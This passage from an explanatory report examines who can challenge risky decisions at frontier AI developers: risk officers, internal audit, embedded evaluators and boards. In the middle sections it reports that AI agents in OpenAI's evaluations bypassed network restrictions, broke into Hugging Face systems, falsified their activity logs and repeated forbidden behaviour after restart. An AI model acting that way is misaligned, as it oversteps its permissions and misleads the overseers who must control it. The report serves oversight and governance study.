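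A developer can avoid much of this problem by dividing the researchers by task. One group would build the filter, and another, with its own manager and budget, would try to break it and report to the chief risk officer. A company with hundreds of safety researchers could staff both groups, but this would be hard for one with ten. A small developer could hire outsiders, although Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers often choose and pay their assessors and may be able to block publication of bad results.

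Imposed risk is a deeper problem because all three lines serve the company's board. As the first section showed, they can work perfectly without protecting outsiders. Defenders of the model can reply that it works with any objective, so a company can tell its risk staff to count harm to the public. Ziosi and colleagues favour a ready-made definition from the safety guideline ISO/IEC Guide 51, which measures risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

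But somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle decide this, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. Until regulators set limits for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own and consult the public. The three lines can help enforce such a limit but cannot make a company choose a strict one. This seems the most serious of the five problems, because better staff or a better organisation chart would not solve it.

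AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research at AI developers. The first line depends on managers knowing what happens in their teams, but a manager cannot read everything that thousands of agents do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Agents had also falsified their own activity logs.

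The case arguably supports having a separate check, since an audit recognised what the engineers had not, although the audit came about two months late. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named human owner, a stated purpose, minimal permissions and an expiry date, while a separate system records what the agent does. The register would restore a responsible person to the first line and give auditors a record that the agent did not write. It would not help much when an agent acts faster than its owner can react, so a developer would also need automatic limits.

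### Proposals that start elsewhere

Safety engineers often start with the product instead of the organisation. They ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In the release example, the developer would have had to argue that blocking 95% of harmful requests is enough, a question that none of the three lines had to answer. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology changing as fast as AI, because they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety.

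Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the power to stop and want companies to answer three questions in public: who inside the company can say no and who is accountable for saying yes, who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

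The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues differs most from the three lines model in what happens after a disagreement. Under the standard model, a chief risk officer can object and an internal auditor can report, but both must persuade somebody else to act. The proposal would place an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, with the power to halt certain training runs, releases and uses of agents. In the release example, the supervisor could have held back the model as soon as the filter failed, if the contract covered models of that capability. Rosenbacke and colleagues criticise plans by Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators employee-level access because the plans, as announced, would not let those evaluators stop anything.

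They also want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. These two figures can reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before resolving important questions about the last one. The figures do not show whether the model is safe.

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication, which one company can do alone. The supervisor would need a contract and eventually a law, and would still depend on the laboratory for information and expertise. They admit that the theories they cite do not show that the measures would work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Readers can still judge, without trusting them, their central point that an office that can only advise cannot stop someone who is determined to go ahead.

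Mehta considers risk across the whole industry. After the 2007–08 crisis, bank regulators added macro-prudential rules, which deal with risks that build up across many banks. Risk could build up across AI companies in a similar way if one trick for defeating safeguards worked on several companies' models. No company's risk team could see the full pattern, so Mehta proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to specialist response teams.

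He would also require stronger safeguards, or "buffers", for riskier models, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. One of his three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Another measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. Suppose employees with full access (weight 1) and an independence weight of 0.3 spend 1,000 hours, while fully independent outsiders (weight 1) spend 500 hours on the public version only, which has an access weight of 0.2. The 1,500 actual hours become 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 + 500 × 1 × 0.2, or 400 weighted hours. Mehta calls his access weights placeholders, and the independence weight of 0.3 is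 only for illustration. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Requirements would tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax in calmer periods. This would help with short release cycles, since faster progress would trigger more checking. But developers would have a reason to game the measures, as banks have done with their own risk estimates. Mehta also lists several differences from banking, including that AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an accountant can audit, and that no central bank could rescue the system after a failure. He concedes that his ratios might look rigorous and give false assurance. The clearinghouse would also rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, so it would still need people inside each company who can challenge the figures before they are submitted.

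## Who can challenge a risky decision inside AI developers today?

Few frontier AI developers describe having anyone like a bank's chief risk officer. They give the job of questioning a dangerous release to people with other titles, whose powers vary. Some can only advise the executives who want to release the model. At Anthropic, one officer has to approve the decision alongside the chief executive.

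### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, checks that the work has enough resources and receives reports of possible violations.

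Under its main procedure, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the dangers and write a draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and their comments go with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors.

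Normally the board and the trust only receive the report. They have to approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can formally block a release by refusing to approve it. The company's governance rules don't cover what happens if the chief executive still wants to go ahead, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. In October 2024 the job went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder can argue with the chief executive as a near equal, and Kaplan understands the models better than most risk managers could. But as chief science officer, he is also close to the research he has to judge.

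Campos and colleagues wanted a chief risk officer who owns no risks and makes no risk decisions. Anthropic's officer runs the policy, interprets it and approves releases under it. This gives the officer much more power than an adviser, but someone who has approved a release may be slow to find fault with it later. As partial protection, staff can report violations anonymously, including to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member must also receive any report about the officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

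Anthropic has also tried an unusual reviewer, its own model Claude. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of its assessment of misaligned AI. Claude has no shares or career to protect, but it was trained by the company whose assessment it reviewed.

### Reviewers at other developers

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks relied more on groups and executives. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February).

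| Developer | Who reviews a dangerous model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, using test results from the Preparedness team and others | The chief executive or a delegate, who may reject the group's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | The councils, which approve the plan for dealing with a model that reaches a warning level |
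| Meta | Research and product teams, joined by other specialists as needed | A "leadership team" |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend what to do | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on "risk owners" for particular dangers. Owning a risk is first-line work, so naming an owner doesn't give anyone the job of challenging that owner.

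OpenAI's group is the clearest example of an adviser. If it recommends a three-month delay and the chief executive refuses, the group can't hold the model back. The delay then depends on the board hearing of the disagreement and stepping in before the release. Google DeepMind's councils have a stronger position because their approval is part of the process. In both companies, however, the reviewers are employees whose careers normally depend on management.

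Microsoft AI, Microsoft's model-building division, has since published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to ever resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for models, but point out that it leaves open which person has the power to shut a model down and decides to use it.

### What SaferAI found in 12 frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria from the design by Campos and colleagues, covering four equally weighted areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed answer with important gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance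 first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| Developer | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |
| Median | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 75% |

The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The study also found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and that most companies leave themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

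A developer that copied the best governance practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75%, 55 points above the median. For risk analysis, the gap is only 22 points. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. If so, companies have less excuse for low scores on governance than on risk analysis.

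The scores measure what companies have promised, not how they behave. A developer will score well if it has a detailed framework that it ignores, and badly if its framework is vague, even if it has a strong risk officer. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of test results), although its framework had led outsiders to expect one. SaferAI also checked whether a process existed on paper but not whether it was any good. Google DeepMind's 12% therefore doesn't prove that its councils are weak, but it suggests that outsiders can't rely on the framework to learn how strong they are.

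SaferAI isn't neutral on everything it measured, because it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second on governance. Campos and Papadatos also worked on both the study and the design behind its criteria. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and has published the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check the scores.

Companies can also weaken a framework by revising it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version that August, so a risk officer who wanted to object could no longer cite them.

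### Anthropic's new policy and the end of the pause commitment

The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The old policy required specified safeguards for more capable models and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company dropped this commitment because it feared that less careful competitors would take the lead while it waited.

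Anthropic now separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises, for example, to keep its existing protections against the use of models for chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. In exchange, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

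Without the pause commitment, a risk officer can still refuse to let a model go ahead, but refusing is harder. Suppose a model crosses a threshold and one required safeguard isn't ready. Under the old policy, the officer could point to the missing safeguard, and the chief executive would have had to break or reinterpret a public commitment to proceed. Now the officer must argue that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, and the chief executive can honestly disagree.

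However, the old rule was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without similar ones. The rule also gave the company a reason to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. This mattered in practice because many of the judgements were close. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

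Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but warmed to it. They had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes an argument between Nathan Calvin, a critic, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin counts the policy change among the signs that the company is abandoning its principles. Amodei answers with a list of costly choices, including a delay to its model Mythos, but concedes that people could suggest ulterior motives for each.

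Later versions restored some outside pressure. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic also promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

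### What makes a risk officer independent

Whether reviewers will use their powers depends largely on whom they report to, how the company pays them, who can dismiss them, who controls their budget and whether they can stop a release.

Shares are the hardest of these to deal with, because AI developers pay many employees partly in shares. For example, a developer might be worth $1 trillion, which Anthropic is expected to exceed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its risk officer owns 0.01% of the shares, worth $100m. A new model is ready, but a better safeguard would take another three months. The delay would reduce the company's value by 2%, because some customers would go elsewhere. Releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of an accident that the delay would prevent. The accident would do $1 trillion of harm in total and cut the company's value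 by 20%.

| | Society as a whole | The risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | At most $20bn | $2m |
| Loss if the accident happens | $1,000bn | $20m |
| Expected loss that the delay avoids | $50bn | $1m |
| Net result of the delay | A gain of at least $30bn | A loss of $1m |

The delay would cost society at most $20bn, because competitors would gain some of what the company loses. Society benefits from the delay if the chance of an accident is above 2%, but the officer benefits financially only if it is above 10%. If the officer can sell the shares soon after the release, before any accident, even a 10% chance doesn't give them a financial reason to delay. When nobody knows whether the chance is 3% or 12%, even an honest officer with $2m at stake may ask fewer questions about the lower estimate.

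A fixed salary would remove this bias, but people with the right skills could earn far more elsewhere in the company. Making the officer hold the shares for ten years would help less. An accident would then also hurt the officer financially, but the delay would still cost $2m. Anthropic requires the external reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company, but its governance rules set no such condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer.

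The other personal threat to a risk officer is dismissal. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the board to hire and fire the head of internal audit, and a company could easily protect its risk officer in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, the company gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although the trust elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. A co-founder who serves as risk officer would therefore be hard to dismiss, while a successor hired from outside would have much less protection.

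Reporting lines affect who hears about a disagreement. OpenAI's advisers make their recommendation to the executives who may want to reject it. At Anthropic, the internal comments also go to the board and the trust, but only after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome to put the challenge on record before the decision. They would show the challengers' names only to an independent supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

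A risk team needs computing power to retest a model. If the research department controls that computing power, the reviewers must ask the people they are reviewing for help. Anthropic makes its officer responsible for ensuring that the policy has sufficient resources, but "sufficient" is open to interpretation. Williams and Freund suggest committing to a minimum level of staff or spending for the published safety goals. Outsiders could check such a commitment, though it would be less flexible.

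The right to stop a release matters most when the other protections fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't count the right to recommend a stop or request a delay as a right to stop a release. They also warn against judging a company by how many releases it has stopped. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative, because an effective reviewer will often fix a problem before a stop becomes necessary.

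Outside evaluators could help if the risk officer gives in. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that evaluators with employee-like access have begun working with Anthropic. They may notice what an officer has missed or decided to ignore. But their access doesn't include a veto, so someone inside the company would still have to act on their warning.

### OpenAI's record

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to research how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had no formal role in approving releases and no way to enforce the promise, but it was the company's most visible internal voice on long-term risk. In May 2024, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to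 get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. A risk officer with $2m in shares could therefore have lost them by resigning and explaining why. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements. Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

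OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it also held back its largest planned run of this kind of training until 28 August. These delays were a sacrifice for a company in a close race. They show that OpenAI's management can stop work when it wants to, but not that a reviewer could have made it stop earlier, when engineers first saw the warning signs in May.

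Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the first repairs also failed, with some of the agents' forbidden behaviour returning within days of OpenAI restarting its evaluations. A reviewer who could only hold back a public release would have had no say over that restart, even though the danger came from a model still in testing. OpenAI's planned new rules would therefore also need to give someone authority over tests and internal use.

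In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is the best evidence so far that internal tests can stop an important product at OpenAI, since the company acted before the public had used the model.

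It is weaker evidence that the Safety Advisory Group is independent. By then OpenAI was already under pressure from the Hugging Face incident, a Senate inquiry and a further pause in training, and executives may have wanted to avoid another scandal whatever their advisers told them. A better test would be whether the group could delay a release that the chief executive wanted when no outsider was watching. The decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would reveal such a case by showing who objected before the decision and whether the objection changed it.

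## What would an internal audit function check at an AI developer?

A risk officer who objects to a release and the board that has to settle the dispute both depend on test results that other people produced. If the tests were poor, both may reach the wrong conclusion. Somebody therefore has to check the tests and the rest of the company's risk management. In most listed companies, internal audit does this checking.

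*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) uses "internal audit" only for the corporate function described earlier, although people in AI often use the term for any check a company makes of its own model. For example, in-house testers might measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while internal auditors would examine whether the company tested for the right weapons and whether anyone acted on the results.

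A board that already hears from a chief risk officer still needs internal auditors. The risk officer reports how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive tells the board how much to trust that report. For example, the risk officer might report that theft of the model weights is less likely because half as many employees can now open the files. The chief audit executive might add that the count leaves out accounts used by software. The risk officer may have been honest, but part-time directors could hardly have found the omission themselves.

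### Schuett's case for the function

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities may mislead, and suggests what auditors could do about each.

| Why a test may mislead | What auditors could do |
|---|---|
| The developer never tested for a particular capability | Review how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for |
| Laboratory results may not carry over to real use | Try to predict later results from earlier ones, to learn how much the tests reveal |
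| The people who built the model interpret the results | Attend their discussions and challenge favourable readings |
| The model may only pretend to behave well during tests | Test for deception themselves, if they have the skills |

Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework or complies only superficially to avoid a costly pause. They could learn this from interviews and internal documents, but not from the published framework.

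Schuett also wants internal audit to receive reports from whistleblowers, while conceding that this is not one of its typical roles. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An auditor could take her concern to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line for staff since April 2024, but its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Such teams normally answer to management, which may be the subject of the complaint.

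One of the three limits Schuett describes is that auditors can slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He counters that rushed releases can hurt developers too, citing the $100bn in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But that example concerns risk to the company, so it gives a developer little reason to accept delays that mainly protect other people.

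Senior managers may also gain informal influence over the auditors. Finally, the quality of the function depends on its staff, and few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and training them in AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and training them in auditing.

### Four design choices

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, sets out what a developer would have to decide before creating an internal audit team, including what to audit.

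| Level | A typical question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter stop a determined attacker? | Quickly, because attackers find new methods | High |
| System | Would anyone notice if an employee copied the weights? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can an executive release a model without the required approvals? | Most slowly | Low |

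These ratings are judgements, but they show why the cheapest audits aren't enough. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet left known security flaws unpatched. A governance audit could have found the paperwork in order. System audits can show whether a company would detect a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Outside evaluators already test models, so a small audit team could reasonably start with systems and governance.

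The developer also has to decide who carries out its internal audits. Its own employees know the company and can work on its secure computers, but outsiders may doubt that they can assess their own company impartially. An accounting or consulting firm can start quickly with established methods, but it needs access to the developer's secrets and may also be selling it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. A company can change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo had fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

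Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major AI models are released about 110 days apart, so three releases could fall between annual audits. They propose auditing governance annually, because it changes slowly, and adding quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something goes wrong. Software could check some controls continuously, but someone would have to audit that software too. More frequent audits also take safety researchers away from their work to give interviews and find documents.

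The hardest decision is how much to let the auditors see. Organisation charts and written procedures are fairly safe to share, but show only how the company intends to work. Interviews and incident records show what staff actually do. At Boeing, for example, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. System logs and model weights provide the most direct evidence, but would do the most damage if they leaked. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine these in a "clean room", on monitored computers that can't export data. Auditors who still can't see enough should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

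### An audit of access to model weights

Suppose a developer has publicly committed to letting only employees with a current, approved need read the weights of its strongest model, and to removing their access within one working day of that need ending. The chief audit executive includes an audit of this commitment in the annual plan because the company rates theft of the weights among its highest risks. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 80 or 100 days for each audit.

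The auditors first turn the commitment into testable criteria: every employee with access has written approval, access ends on time, and nobody else can read the files.

The company granted access 600 times last year. The auditors choose 60 of these grants at random and find a valid approval for each. If 30 of the 600 had lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have missed all of them only about 4% of the time, so the auditors can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the grants were faulty. This would be good enough for travel expenses, but not for access, because a thief needs only one account. For the other two criteria, the auditors therefore use electronic records to check every case.

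For all 250 employees who had access and then left or changed teams, the auditors compare personnel records with the times the storage system removed their access. They also take the list of current accounts directly from the storage system, because the security team's list may be incomplete. They interview engineers about how they reach the files in practice.

The system removed access on time in 238 cases. The other 12 employees had changed teams, and their managers had forgotten to tell the security team. The storage system also lists nine accounts that belong to software, including AI agents. Nobody has been reviewing these accounts because the commitment covers only employees. The late removals are a failure to operate the control properly, while the unreviewed software accounts result from a flaw in its design, which would remain even if every manager followed the rules.

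The auditors' report to the board's audit committee might include this summary:

| | Late removals | Software accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Medium | High |
| Finding | 12 of 250 employees kept access for 4 to 60 days too long; logs show that none of them opened the files | Nine accounts can read the weights without any regular review |
| Possible effect | A thief could have used one of their passwords | An intruder or a misbehaving agent could copy the weights unnoticed |
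| Recommendation | Connect the personnel and storage systems so that access ends automatically | Name an owner for each account and delete those that nobody needs |
| Management's response | Agrees, and will finish by the end of March | Will name owners, but refuses to delete any account before the current training run ends |
| Responsible | Head of security | Head of research computing |

The committee can accept the refusal or ask the chief executive to justify it. The committee also learns that the company has not kept a public commitment, which the risk officer's figures might never have shown. The auditors return in April to test whether the new connection works.

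The auditors needed to see the records of who could open the weights, but not the weights themselves. If the security team had withheld those records, the auditors could have confirmed the written approvals but would have missed the software accounts with access. Even a clean result would not have shown that the weights were safe from a state's hackers, who may get in without an employee's account.

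### Does internal audit work?

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention, higher financial performance and a decline in perceived risk. These links may exist partly because well-run companies also pay for good auditors. Perceived risk is a particularly weak measure, since it can fall when an audit reassures a department's managers without making the department safer.

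None of this research measures the effect on catastrophic AI risk. In 2024, Schuett still knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit function. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on developers' overall governance or on whether they followed their safety frameworks.

Schuett cites five studies and concludes that staying independent of senior management is an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. One cause may be that auditors need executives' goodwill to get documents quickly, and so hesitate to embarrass them. A study of computer-system audits by Merhout and Havelka (2008), which Schuett adapts to AI, lists support from senior management and mutual trust among the factors critical to an audit's success. Reporting directly to the board helps, but Schuett thinks a developer also needs outsiders.

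### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

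Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is a big improvement on METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on AI sabotage, in which METR relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence.

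Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker positions. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but the two companies already run a joint business group and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

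OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower projects by four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, a plan it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

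| | Internal audit | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All risk management | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Main audience | The board | The public | The public |
| Talking to staff | Unrestricted | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
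| Limits on publication | Reports normally stay inside the company | Anthropic can ask for removals in a few narrow categories | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information, and must confirm what staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently |

Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, still judges that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist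 yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators permanently station inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation and on negotiated terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as of 5 October both developers were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions.

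With so many people checking different things, the board can receive many reports and still miss a risk that none of them covers. Combined assurance means coordinating internal and external checks to prevent this. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with the other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. Schuett adds that all providers should use the same terms and risk thresholds so that the board can compare their findings. OpenAI's four projects all concern how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour, and none of the announced topics is theft of the weights. A chief audit executive who listed every major risk beside the people checking it would see that gap and could assign the company's own auditors to check it.

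## What do the boards of AI developers oversee?

Risk officers, internal auditors and outside evaluators can all find a problem, but if the chief executive rejects their findings, only the board can overrule that decision. How well a board can do this depends on which directors have the job, how much they know and whether they could accept the consequences of using their powers.

### Risk committees and audit committees

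Most large companies have an audit committee, and American stock exchanges require one. It hires and supervises the external auditor, reviews the accounts and hears complaints about them. A risk committee focuses more on future risks. Both might consider the theft of model weights, but they would ask different questions about it.

| | Audit committee | Risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Whether reports are accurate and controls work | How much risk the company should take |
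| Question about stolen weights | Did the company remove former employees' access on time? | Should the company train this model before its security can keep out a state's hackers? |
| Hears mainly from | The chief audit executive and the external auditor | The chief risk officer |

Large American banks offer the most developed model of board risk oversight. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires the risk committee of a large bank holding company to have a written charter, meet at least quarterly and report directly to the full board. The committee's chair must be independent, which rules out recent employees and close relatives of executives. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so an executive can't keep a warning from the directors.

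These are minimum rules, and a bank could meet them with one expert and several members who mostly defer to that expert. They aim to protect the bank and the financial system, so an AI developer that adopted them would have to broaden them to cover harm to the public.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the Superalignment team broke up. OpenAI (2024) said that the committee would make recommendations to the full board and that its members included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to examine. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

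Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. According to the Foundation, the committee also oversees safety and security practices at OpenAI Group.

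The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say in its recapitalization because they supervise charitable assets. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the conditions included that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI prioritises safety and uses charitable assets for their intended purpose.

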